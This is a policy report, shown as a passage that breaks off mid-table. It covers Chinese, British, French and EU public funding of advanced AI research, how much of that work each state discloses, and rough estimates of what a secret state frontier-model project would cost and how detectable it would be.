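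Spending on computing is a poor guide to how much research it supports. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites a state think tank's estimate that China's rate of cloud use is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that run their own data centres instead of using cloud services. These scattered centres compete for scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than the big cloud companies could. Local governments also rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. RAND criticises China's distribution of AI chips among companies as inefficient.

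### Plans that name general AI

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is still the clearest case of a Chinese state body whose purpose is AGI. The education ministry backs it along with the city and the science ministry, and Peking and Tsinghua universities are partners, according to Johnson. In 2024 a software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre with AGI in its name. The centre studies how large models work and develops software for running programs in parallel.

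In 2023, Beijing's city government promised shared computing, open training data, platforms for evaluating general AI, and research on new ways to build it. In April 2025, Shanghai issued a notice on what Johnson translates as "new generation AGI". The notice lists embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as separate fields. Shenzhen has state-backed AI laboratories, but this does not show that the city is aiming for AGI.

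General AI gets half a sentence in China's national plan for 2026–2030. Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that it is absent from the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for that year only. She infers that officials consider general AI worth exploring but not urgent. Whether the 2017 plan named general AI depends on the translation.

### One phrase, two readings

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue in an interview, Kuo's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that the difference is unimportant. They say the AI researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as "AGI". Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents and finds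 that writers use the two terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

The origin of a term does not show what an official means by it twenty years later, and CSET's own reports translate this one inconsistently. *China's Cognitive AI Research* translates it as "General Purpose AI", then says the 2017 plan names "General AI" as a key to dominating the field. *China's Advanced AI Research* rejects the term AGI as ambiguous and refers instead to broadly capable AI that can work on its own in new situations.

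The disputed passage in the 2017 plan is one item in a list of basic theories to study, under the heading of big data. Johnson translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and takes it as evidence that AGI was a research target from the start. DigiChina's translators wrote "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which sounds like shared tools for handling data. The Chinese word order allows both readings, because *tongyong* ("general" or "common") can describe either the intelligence or the models.

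DigiChina's reading fits the surrounding list better. A few lines later, its translation includes "common swarm intelligence computing paradigms", where "common" plainly means usable for many tasks. Johnson also writes later in the same article that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term AGI, which weakens the other reading. The 2017 plan is still ambitious, even if that phrase does not refer to AGI. Elsewhere it calls for machines with common sense, and for systems combining people and machines whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

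The 2026 plan better supports the AGI reading. Its sentence can mean "explore paths to AGI" or "explore ways of developing general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that the term could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017, but argues that this reading no longer works because the new plan distinguishes general AI from general-purpose large models. The plan's next sentence is about developing such models alongside specialised ones. If "general AI" meant the same models, the planners would be looking for a path to something they were already telling industry to use. The phrase therefore probably refers to something beyond today's large models, although the planners do not say that it must match a human.

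### A drive for AGI or a plan to spread AI?

Analysts disagree about what the Chinese state mainly wants from AI, and the translation is only part of the dispute. Hannas and Chang have argued for years that American observers watch the wrong research. Large language models are one possible route to AGI, but Chinese institutes also study the brain for clues and build systems that learn by acting in the physical world. Hannas and Chang say Chinese efforts to link neuroscience and AI began in 1999 or earlier. By 2006 a national science plan listed brain science and cognition among its top priorities, but no ministry notice mentioned AI until 2015.

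Their main recent example is Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that leading state-funded institutes are exploring ways to reach AGI by putting AI into real environments. The city would use AI in industry, commerce and public administration, including the supervision of residents, and the systems would learn from the resulting data. According to The Washington Times (2025), the scheme is to spread from Wuhan to the rest of Hubei province and then across the country. Hannas also collected government funding plans for 2024 and 2025 that covered several brain-inspired approaches as well as large generative models.

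Johnson goes further, arguing that AGI has become central to national strategy. The main evidence Johnson cites is the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and calls for AI in science, industry, consumption and government. Johnson argues that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark by making AI agents and large models the foundation of the future economy.

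The other side sees the same plan as evidence that Beijing cares more about using AI than about building AGI. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke says the plan never mentions AGI and aims to turn AI from chat into products and services. RAND finds that discussion in Beijing is less abstract than in Washington and focuses on economic uses. GMF reads the 2026–2030 plan the same way in *China's Next Technology Push*. China has a domestic motive for this focus, since its population is ageing and shrinking and it wants robots to replace retiring workers.

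Some of these analysts also deny that there is a race. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a two-sided race powerful but misleading. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-linked people and organisations constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics, but it names important exceptions in the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, who both talk openly about AGI.

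Gong's point that the plan never mentions AGI is a strong reply to Johnson, who has to infer AGI from the text, but it is weaker evidence that officials don't care about AGI. Gong says the plan doesn't mention chips either, and the Chinese government has spent heavily on chips for more than a decade. He adds that these omissions don't mean officials fail to see the importance of AGI or chips.

Wuhan is hard to count as evidence for either side. A robot that sorts parcels there is the kind of AI application that the AI Plus plan promotes. If researchers train a more general system on its data, the robot is also part of the route to AGI that Hannas and colleagues describe. The leadership's decade of enthusiasm for AI in general also fits both positions. In ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, the believers cite that enthusiasm, and the sceptics reply that officials put their effort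 into facial recognition, surveillance and self-driving cars.

Funding for research with no obvious near-term use is more useful evidence, and the Beijing institute and the brain-inspired programmes show that the state pays for some. The documents support the claim that China funds AGI research within a policy mainly concerned with applications, but they do not show that there is a single national AGI project or a deadline. How much China spends on AGI is unknown, and Hannas himself told *The Washington Times* that nobody has exact figures.

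### Estimates of what the state spends

High estimates of Chinese spending circulated in Washington before anyone had published a careful one. A speaker at a US Air Force event put the spending at $12 billion, rising to at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) checked such claims against public data and estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018.

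For civilian research, the study combined finance ministry figures with published data from the Natural Science Foundation and the key research programme. Its defence estimate was rougher and relied on finance ministry spending with no stated purpose, at least part of which the researchers believed was military. They gave no numerical margin of error and had only "low to moderate confidence" in the total, but they were more confident that the true figure was not tens of billions a year. The study is therefore more useful for ruling out the largest claims than for establishing how much China spends.

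CSET's Chinese version of the study adds that public spending probably leaned toward applied research and product development. This is consistent with Luong's testimony, because a state can pay for most of a country's basic research and still spend most of its own research budget on applications. CSET also thought China was probably not spending much more than the United States.

Military tenders give more detail about what the state buys. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examines purchases that the Chinese military and state-owned arms companies announced between April and November 2020. The South China Morning Post reported that CSET looked at more than 18,300 contracts. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains the 343 that the researchers classed as related to AI, or just under 2 percent. The newspaper also reported that China's military might be spending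 at least as much on AI as America's, but said that secrecy made both totals hard to calculate.

A later and much larger CSET dataset covers 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. The winners included 1,560 organisations, and the study closely examined 338 repeat winners, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China’s army to rival the US*. Suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts. The money therefore reaches many firms whose names would not suggest that they are military contractors.

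*China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, studies an earlier stage of buying, using thousands of requests for proposals that the military published in the same two years. Officers asked for better sensors, help with decisions, and software that combines data from different sources. Requests and awards show what the military wants and whom it chose to pay, but not whether the products work.

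The purchases described in these studies are mostly narrow military tools. *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET study, reports Chinese military interest in undersea drones and in jamming American sensors. Public tenders document a large market for military AI, but any claim about a secret AGI programme behind them is a guess, because the most sensitive contracts are the least likely to be made public.

### State and private money

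By one measure, Chinese state investment is far larger than CSET's research estimate suggests. Economists cited by Enikos estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $7.7 billion a year. CSET had estimated that guidance funds invested at most a few billion dollars a year in private AI activity, and warned that even this might be too high.

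The two estimates may both be roughly right, since annual investment probably grew after 2018. They also count different things. Adding the $184 billion to the research estimate would combine purchases of shares in AI companies, which may do much besides AI, with spending on research.

American private spending is larger still. Enikos puts private AI funding in the United States at $285 billion for 2025. Brookings reported in March 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for the year. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned capital spending at about $725 billion. RAND puts private investment by Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance in the tens of billions.

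| Sum | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| A few billion dollars | Chinese public spending on AI research and development, as CSET estimates it | 2018 |
| More than $6.1 billion | Direct Chinese state investment in eight computing clusters | To mid-2024 |
| $8.2 billion | One Chinese state-led fund for AI start-ups | The fund's full size |
| More than $184 billion | Investment by Chinese state-guided funds in AI companies | 2000–2023 |
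| $285 billion | Private AI funding in the United States | 2025 |
| About $725 billion | Planned capital spending by four American companies | 2026 |

In one year, American private investors invested about one and a half times as much as Chinese state-guided funds did over 24 years. The gap may since have narrowed, because the Chinese government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2025. But some of that money is in loans, and China may take years to spend the rest. The same sum may also pay for more researchers in Wuhan than in San Francisco, while export controls can make advanced chips harder to buy in China regardless of price.

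Most of the American money is also not strictly for AGI research. The four companies' capital spending pays for buildings and chips used both to serve ordinary customers and to train new models. Still, spending on this scale suggests that even a large hidden increase in Chinese state research would not by itself put China ahead in total spending.

### Secrecy law and closed databases

Chinese agencies still publish some of their calls for research. In July 2026, seven government departments invited bids for 24 tasks, including brain-inspired intelligence and humanoid robots, according to *China launches innovation task program targeting AI, robotics and key tech* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. Such calls show what officials want to fund. To learn what the money achieved, outsiders also need to know who won, how much they received and what resulted, but this information may be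 spread across different databases or not published at all.

Officials now have more legal grounds to withhold such records. China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, effective 1 May. State secrets already included scientific and technological matters that affect national security. The revision added a duty to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The category resembles "controlled unclassified information" in the United States.

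Another new provision requires agencies to guard against leaks that arise when someone gathers and links pieces of data that become secret only in combination. Researchers use tenders in a similar way. One notice for a computer server reveals little, but a few hundred from the same unit might show what it is building. An official could reasonably read the law as a reason to publish fewer notices.

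That is an inference from the text of the law, and the military did not immediately stop publishing notices. CSET's two later collections run to December 2024, eight months after the revision took effect. The law may have had more effect on what each notice contains, or on the most sensitive projects, and a count of notices would not show either change.

Access from abroad began to shrink before the revision. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to parts of its collection, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese sources had helped prompt wider restrictions, which also affected company records.

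These limits make it hard to tell whether a funder has stopped publishing or only shut out foreign readers. From abroad, a grant list that now requires a Chinese login looks the same as one that officials have deleted. If researchers count fewer AI tenders after 2024, the military may have bought less, published less, or blocked foreign visitors. A search from inside China could rule out blocking, but the person who ran it might break the secrecy law by sending the results abroad.

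## What do other states fund and disclose?

Britain and France fund AI research that could contribute to AGI, but they withhold different information from the public. Britain's research agency publishes the names of the people and companies it funds, but the public has almost no right to see its other records. France publicizes its military AI supercomputer but classifies the work done on it. The European Union (EU) and several of its members are jointly buying a more open supercomputer. None of these programmes has AGI as its stated goal, unlike the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

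### Britain's research agency

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it succeeded. Parliament created it in 2022 on the model of DARPA, but without a military mission, and it opened in January 2023 with £800 million. The government has since promised it at least £1 billion for 2025 to 2029. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, who used to run an office at DARPA, writes in the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the agency has committed more than £500 million to over 200 research teams. Only part of that is for AI, since ARIA also funds work on crops, brain implants and the climate.

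The AI work closest to AGI is a set of 12 short projects on "AI scientists". ARIA asked for systems that could carry out research from start to finish, according to *AI Scientists Funding Call*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge. Such a system would think of a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, interpret the results and write them up. ARIA names the projects and most of their leaders on a public page, *AI Scientist*. One is titled "Hermes: A Self-Improving AI Scientist to Discover and Refine DNA Delivery". Delivering DNA into cells is a narrow task, although "self-improving" sounds like a step toward AGI. The title alone doesn't show how much the system can improve or at what.

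Another programme, Scaling Compute, aims to cut the cost of AI computing by a factor of 1,000. ARIA doubled its investment in February 2026 and announced a £50 million laboratory where start-ups can demonstrate new AI hardware. Much cheaper hardware would help anyone trying to build AGI, as well as everyone else who uses AI. A third programme, described in *ARIA Scaling Trust*, funds open-source tools that let AI agents negotiate and check each other's actions. It is part of a wider initiative of nearly £50 million.

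ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed direction because AI advanced faster than its planners expected. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The planners hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its actions against those guarantees. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA also redirected £18 million, originally set aside for further training of AI models, to tools that help AI agents prove that software and other systems meet their specifications.

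This is unusually direct evidence of a public funder changing its spending in response to the pace of AI, as funding meant as insurance should. But ARIA moved the money within the programme without saying that AGI was near, so we can't infer a forecast from the change. The programme's total is less certain than the £18 million. Longterm Wiki, which uses AI models to check claims against web pages, found a figure of £59 million on ARIA's site in one check and no total in another.

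Outsiders can see which work ARIA cancelled as well as which it kept. Funders often stop listing plans they have abandoned, but ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists the call for proposals for the cancelled work, with a note about the cancellation.

### The argument over freedom of information

Britain's Freedom of Information Act, like the American one, normally exempts certain kinds of information, such as commercial secrets, and leaves the rest of a public body's records open to requests. But Parliament excluded ARIA from the Act altogether. *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022), by mySociety, a charity that campaigned against the decision, says very few public bodies are excluded this way. Its other examples include the Queen and MI5, the domestic security service.

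Ministers' main argument for excluding ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act was about workload. They did not cite national security, and ARIA does not do MI5's kind of work. Lord Callanan, the Conservative minister who took the ARIA bill through the House of Lords in 2021, said that the agency would employ people "in the tens" and attract a disproportionate number of requests, and he did not want scientific experts to spend their time answering them. The website Parallel Parliament reprints his speeches in *All 6 Lord Callanan contributions to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*.

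Callanan also objected to the Freedom of Information Act itself, calling it "a truly malign piece of legislation". He said officials communicate differently when they know their private conversations may become public. He thought Parliament could hold ARIA to account in other ways. The agency must publish an annual report and accounts, the National Audit Office examines its spending, and parliamentary committees can question its staff. Universities and government departments that work with ARIA must still answer freedom of information requests about that work.

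Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, from Labour, disputed the workload argument by pointing out that DARPA received about 47 requests and that individual British research councils received no more. Callanan replied that DARPA was a poor comparison because Americans may have to pay a fee. This didn't address the research councils, which work under British rules. When Clement-Jones pressed him about the councils, Callanan said ARIA would be "a fairly new and exciting agency".

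The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, and a newspaper trade body also wanted the Act to cover ARIA. News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption* quotes a Labour peer whom both had briefed. Research Professional News (2021) reported another objection, a peer's warning that the exemption would "engender mistrust" of an agency with £800 million to spend.

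On 14 December 2021 the Lords voted 134 to 126 against an amendment to bring ARIA under the Act, according to UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021). All 64 Labour peers who voted supported the amendment.

Labour kept the exemption after it came to power. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025), Clement-Jones reminded the science minister, Lord Vallance, that Labour had called the secrecy "worrying". Vallance, who had served on ARIA's board before he became a minister, said the government had "no plans" to change the law. He argued that DARPA's founders had succeeded because, unlike their foreign imitators, they did not keep researchers "on too short a leash". When Clement-Jones pointed out that American freedom of information law covers DARPA, Vallance answered that DARPA is much larger than ARIA.

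As evidence of the workload, Vallance said ARIA had spent 300 hours over the previous few months, or about eight weeks' work for one person, on requests for environmental information, which it must still answer under separate rules. That is a real burden for a small agency, but it would not have stopped ARIA from running its programmes. The figure is also a poor guide to how many people would ask about AI, since ARIA funds experiments in cooling the planet that were already controversial.

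ARIA's exemption is broader than protecting secrets requires. Callanan acknowledged that the Act already exempts commercially confidential information, but said that staff would still have to process each request. An ordinary public body could refuse to release a start-up's chip design but might have to release its own reasons for choosing that start-up, whereas ARIA can withhold both.

### What ARIA publishes anyway

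ARIA is less secretive than the law's opponents feared. Vallance told the Lords that it publishes the recipients of its programme funding, its operating costs and the regional distribution of its spending. In one quarterly disclosure, ARIA (2026) listed a planned £5 million contract with a partner in its AI hardware laboratory, lasting 15 months from July 2026. In another, ARIA (2026) listed changes to existing contracts by supplier and value, but withheld the name of an individual consultant.

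These lists show where much of the money went. They don't show which proposals ARIA rejected, what its reviewers thought of them or why it preferred one company to another. Anyone can ask the universities that took part, because they remain under the Act, but companies don't have to answer. This matters because ARIA funds many companies. *The Guardian* reported in May 2026 that ARIA had given £23 million to nine American technology firms, and one economist accused it of using taxpayers' money to expand the industry's power in the US.

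The government cannot require ARIA to produce a strategy or tell it how to divide its budget. Callanan said the law also deliberately limits what information the secretary of state can demand. He wanted to protect the agency's scientists from political pressure. ARIA can therefore keep some of its decisions from both the public and the government without classifying anything.

Parliament separately exempted ARIA from procurement law, so it can sign research contracts almost as quickly as a private company. Callanan compared this to DARPA's "other transaction" agreements. In return, ministers promised that an independent auditor would report every year on ARIA's purchases.

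### Buying shares in AI companies

In April 2026 the British government set up the Sovereign AI Fund, which has £500 million to invest in British AI companies. It usually buys shares worth £1 million to £10 million, and can offer a company up to a million hours of computing on advanced chips in public supercomputers. Its stated aims are to build AI at home and depend less on foreign suppliers. This is industrial policy, like the Alvey Programme of the 1980s, but the state now becomes a part-owner of the companies.

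One of the fund's first four investments was in Ineffable Intelligence, whose goal is much closer to AGI than the fund's own. David Silver, who previously led work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at Google DeepMind, founded the company to build systems that learn for themselves and discover new knowledge instead of imitating human data. The other three companies work on computing infrastructure, medicines and new materials. The government announced the deal with Ineffable Intelligence, but someone who read only the fund's stated aims would not guess that it had invested in this kind of research.

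The government names the companies but has little reason to publish their methods, because much of a start-up's share value comes from its unpublished research. We can infer from the state's financial interest as a shareholder that it may also come to prefer secrecy it would not have wanted from a university.

The fund has a separate £282 million for grants to create shared resources such as datasets and automated laboratories, and the government has since added £140 million, partly for robotics. Some venture capitalists called the original £500 million a "drop in the ocean". That sum is less than 0.1 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026.

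UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is initially giving about £8 million each to two university-based laboratories that look for fundamentally new ways to build AI. The argument for them is that Britain cannot win by outspending the largest technology companies on data and computing, so it needs a method that uses less of both. A new learning method might do more to bring AGI closer than many larger grants would, but the laboratories' stated aims are efficiency, openness and a national AI capability.

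### France's military AI agency

France created its defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, described its work to members of parliament in January 2025 at a hearing open to the press, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). He described three uses of AI: office software of the kind any large organisation needs, tools that help commanders understand and plan operations, and real-time systems in weapons such as missiles. AMIAD had delivered a chatbot for the ministry and worked with the army, which had demonstrated an anti-drone gun with assisted aiming.

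These uses are narrow by Senator Rounds's definition, and Rondepierre did not present AGI as a goal. Some of the agency's research is more general. A team at the École polytechnique, near Paris, does basic research and publishes scientific papers. Army Recognition reports that AMIAD also has a three-year agreement with Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of large language models. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint research on robotics and on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Better multimodal models could also help Mistral's commercial products.

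Rondepierre told the hearing that Mistral gains a reputation for reliability from working with the armed forces. He did not want to turn it into a defence company, because that would distract it from its main business. DARPA offers the same reputational benefit to American developers that join AI Forge.

#### The published sums

The ministry's plan for defence AI is worth about €2 billion up to 2030, but AMIAD doesn't control all of it. Rondepierre gave the total as €1.8 billion and said that many projects remain with the ministry's arms procurement agency. One member of parliament asked how much of the €700 million budgeted for a combat drone in 2025 would go to AI. Rondepierre explained who ran the programme but did not give a figure.

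ActuIA, a French news site about AI, reports that AMIAD has a budget of €300 million but does not say over what period. That is close to one year's share of the €2 billion, so the figure may be yearly spending on all defence AI. This is a guess, because outsiders can learn little from a published figure when nobody says what it covers.

#### A classified supercomputer

In October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced Asgard, a military supercomputer that had not yet been built. It named the contractors, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange, and the site, the fort of Mont-Valérien outside Paris. It said the machine would be the most powerful classified computer in Europe dedicated to AI, and that the armed forces would use it to process confidential data. France inaugurated Asgard in September 2025, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military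 AI Supercomputer* (2025).

According to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*, Asgard is meant to train and run models that cannot leave a secure site. The public therefore knows that Asgard exists and where its models are, but its results are secret, including what the models can do. The claim that Asgard is Europe's most powerful classified AI computer is also hard to check, because another country could secretly have a more powerful one.

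Rondepierre said that retraining a large language model for defence in a reasonable time would take up "the entire current computer". He apparently meant Asgard, which was then on order. If so, the machine could adapt an existing model but would struggle to train a frontier model from scratch while also doing its other work. Rondepierre also said that France was not operating on the same scale as the United States or China, but that his budget was enough for his task.

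The hearing also showed what the ministry will and won't discuss in public. Rondepierre talked freely about staff numbers, recruitment and the agency's partners. When members asked about cyber operations and the fight against foreign propaganda, he said he could not give details in public and offered to provide more in another setting. He said AMIAD detects faked videos and builds systems that devise a response, but he did not describe the responses.

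Secrecy makes Rondepierre's work harder. He said the ministry still manages secret data much as it managed paper documents locked in safes, keeping intelligence, equipment and logistics records in separate systems at different levels of classification. An AI model may need all of these records together, and he called finding a way to combine them his main challenge for 2025.

France may disclose less in future. On 19 June 2026 the defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defence AI an "essential security interest", according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). EU treaty law uses nearly the same words where it allows a member state to withhold information and to depart from ordinary rules when it buys arms. The ministry presented the decision as a response to rapid changes in warfare and the need to be ready for a major conflict by 2030. The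 expectation of more secrecy is an inference from the legal wording.

### A shared European computer

The EU's supercomputing organisation is buying a machine called Alice Recoque with its own money and contributions from France, the Netherlands and Greece. GENCI, the public body that represents France in the project, puts the total at €554 million over five years. The computer is "exascale", meaning it can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. Installation was due to start in 2026.

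Greece's digital minister said the machine would give his country's start-ups, researchers and universities access to advanced tools. Its owners want outsiders to use it, so they need to make its existence known. The cost would also be hard to hide when several governments each have to approve a share. But scientists will also use the machine for research outside AI, so the €554 million is not all AI spending. The published price also won't show how much computing went to any one project.

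### Why states publish what they do

| Programme | AGI named as a goal? | Budget published? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA (Britain) | No; the aim is scientific breakthroughs | Yes, including planned contracts | Partly; several AI programmes require or produce open-source tools |
| Sovereign AI Fund (Britain) | No; the aim is a national AI industry | Yes, for the fund as a whole | Mostly up to the companies |
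| AMIAD and Asgard (France) | No; the aim is military use | Broad totals, with unclear boundaries | Basic research yes; classified work no |
| Alice Recoque (EU and three members) | No; the aim is computing for research and industry | Yes, €554 million over five years | Too early |

In these cases, how much a state publishes depends little on how close the research is to AGI and more on who will use the result. ARIA names the people who are building AI scientists, while France may classify software that only recognises drones. France has reason to hide a military tool if an enemy could learn to defeat it, but researchers can use a shared computer only if they know it exists.

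Publicity also helps states attract staff and collaborators. AMIAD has to recruit AI specialists who could earn more in private companies, and advertising a powerful computer probably helps. Callanan similarly expected ARIA to be open because it had "an identity to build and collaborators to attract". A state that publishes for these reasons will tend to announce budgets, partners and new machines, and to say less about rejected proposals, disappointing tests and the reasons for its choices. ARIA's openness about its cancelled call for proposals is a welcome exception.

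All four programmes are European, and their sponsors answer to elected parliaments that can question them publicly. The same pattern may not hold in Russia, or even in democracies such as Japan and South Korea. Still, the pattern suggests that a state's openness about its budget is weak evidence of openness about its results, since France published the location of its classified computer a year before switching it on.

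## How much hidden work is there, and could a large secret project be found?

Nobody outside government knows how much secret research toward AGI exists, but outsiders can work out roughly how large a secret project would have to be and what traces it would leave. A state that trained a frontier model from scratch at its own site would need billions of dollars' worth of chips and more electricity than 100,000 homes use, and it would struggle to hide them from a capable intelligence agency. It could avoid leaving most of those traces by copying someone else's model or by working inside a company's data centres.

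The United States certainly does some secret AI work on the Pentagon's classified networks, as does France on its military supercomputer. It is reasonable to infer that both countries adapt models in ways they don't disclose. It is unknown whether any state has gone further and secretly trained a model to rival those of the leading companies.

### Two attempts to count AGI projects

Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, have twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, with a presence in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, since the second survey's methods identified at least 70 projects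 that had been active in 2017.

The researchers searched academic papers, project websites, news articles, and databases of companies and computer code, mainly in English. They classified each project by its institution, country, goals, size, openness and military links. In 2020, 33 projects published at least some of their code, five offered it on request, and the researchers found none for 34.

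Nine of the 72 projects had identifiable military links, seven of them American and two Chinese. Most links involved basic research, often with money from agencies such as DARPA. The main exceptions were Cyc, which had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and Soar, whose affiliated company advertised military applications. Two projects had no military links, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the other 61 had any. The apparent decline from ten military-linked projects in 2017 may be a counting error, because the researchers named only nine for that year.

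Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from the public record that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They excluded secret military programmes from their study and treated their count as a lower bound.

The researchers suggested that they might have missed about six projects in 2020, because six of the projects active in 2017 had no public profile until later. This is a fair guess for start-ups that have not yet launched a website, but not for classified programmes, which may never have a public profile.

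Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The 2020 survey excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many of these projects to count, and they would have dominated the results. But deep learning is the basis of today's frontier models. Projects have also grown. The survey classed a project as large if it had about 50 or more full-time staff, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,254 named contributors to Google's Gemini.

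### What secret budgets could pay for

The US government publishes annual budget totals for the National Intelligence Program and the Military Intelligence Program. For fiscal year 2026 the administration requested $81.9 billion for the first and $33.6 billion for the second, or $115.5 billion together. In 2024 the two programs received $106.3 billion.

The government does not publish how much of this money each agency receives or how much goes to AI. The totals also leave out secret weapons development at the Pentagon and the Energy Department, because it is not intelligence work. The best public breakdown dates from 2013, when *The Washington Post* published leaked parts of that year's secret budget request, which included $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for the National Security Agency.

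To see whether such budgets could contain a frontier AI project, suppose a state wants to train one model using 5×10²⁶ operations, roughly what outside analysts estimated for the largest models of 2025. The state buys 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

A site with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts (MW) if each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s.

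An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole site performs 4×10¹⁹. At that rate, 5×10²⁶ operations would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

The cost is less certain. At $35,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the hardware costs $3.5 billion. A building with power and cooling might cost $12 million per megawatt, or $1.8 billion, bringing the total to $5.3 billion. Electricity for the run would cost about $42 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. These figures exclude salaries and the chip time developers need for experiments and failed runs before they can risk a run this long.

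The $5.3 billion is less than 5 percent of the intelligence request for 2026, and the government could spread the cost over several years. It is also less than 1 percent of the roughly $725 billion that the four big American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

By these figures, the US government could afford to hide a frontier training run in its secret budget, though this is not evidence that it has. Such a project would still be small compared with the companies' work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and 100,000 chips would be about half of one percent of that. A secret project of that size would probably fall behind the companies unless it had better methods or could use theirs.

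### Where the estimate fails

A state that steals model weights doesn't need to train the model. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the model, and two ordinary eight-chip servers could run a copy. The state would need many more chips to run thousands of copies, but it could begin studying and adapting the model in a small room.

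States have the means to attempt such a theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes cyber-espionage organisations with more than 1,000 people, which can combine hacking, insider recruitment and hardware tampering over several years. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report whose authors had heard of an attack on a leading US company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. They did not name the company, and their account doesn't establish that the thief took model weights.

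A state could also place its project inside a company. The data centre would be publicly known, its electricity bill would look normal, and the researchers would have ordinary jobs. If the company had a million chips, the 100,000 in the example would be a tenth of its capacity, and an outsider looking at the building could not tell what those chips were doing. A search for secret sites is least likely to find this arrangement, because the project would be at a known site.

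The amount of compute needed may also fall. If researchers found a training method ten times more efficient, 10,000 chips could do the same job in 145 days. The table shows how quickly a site shrinks and lists the outward signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for each size.

| Chips | Site power | Time for 5×10²⁶ operations | Operations possible in 145 days | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
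| 100,000 | 150 MW | 145 days | 5×10²⁶ | Very large cooling plant |
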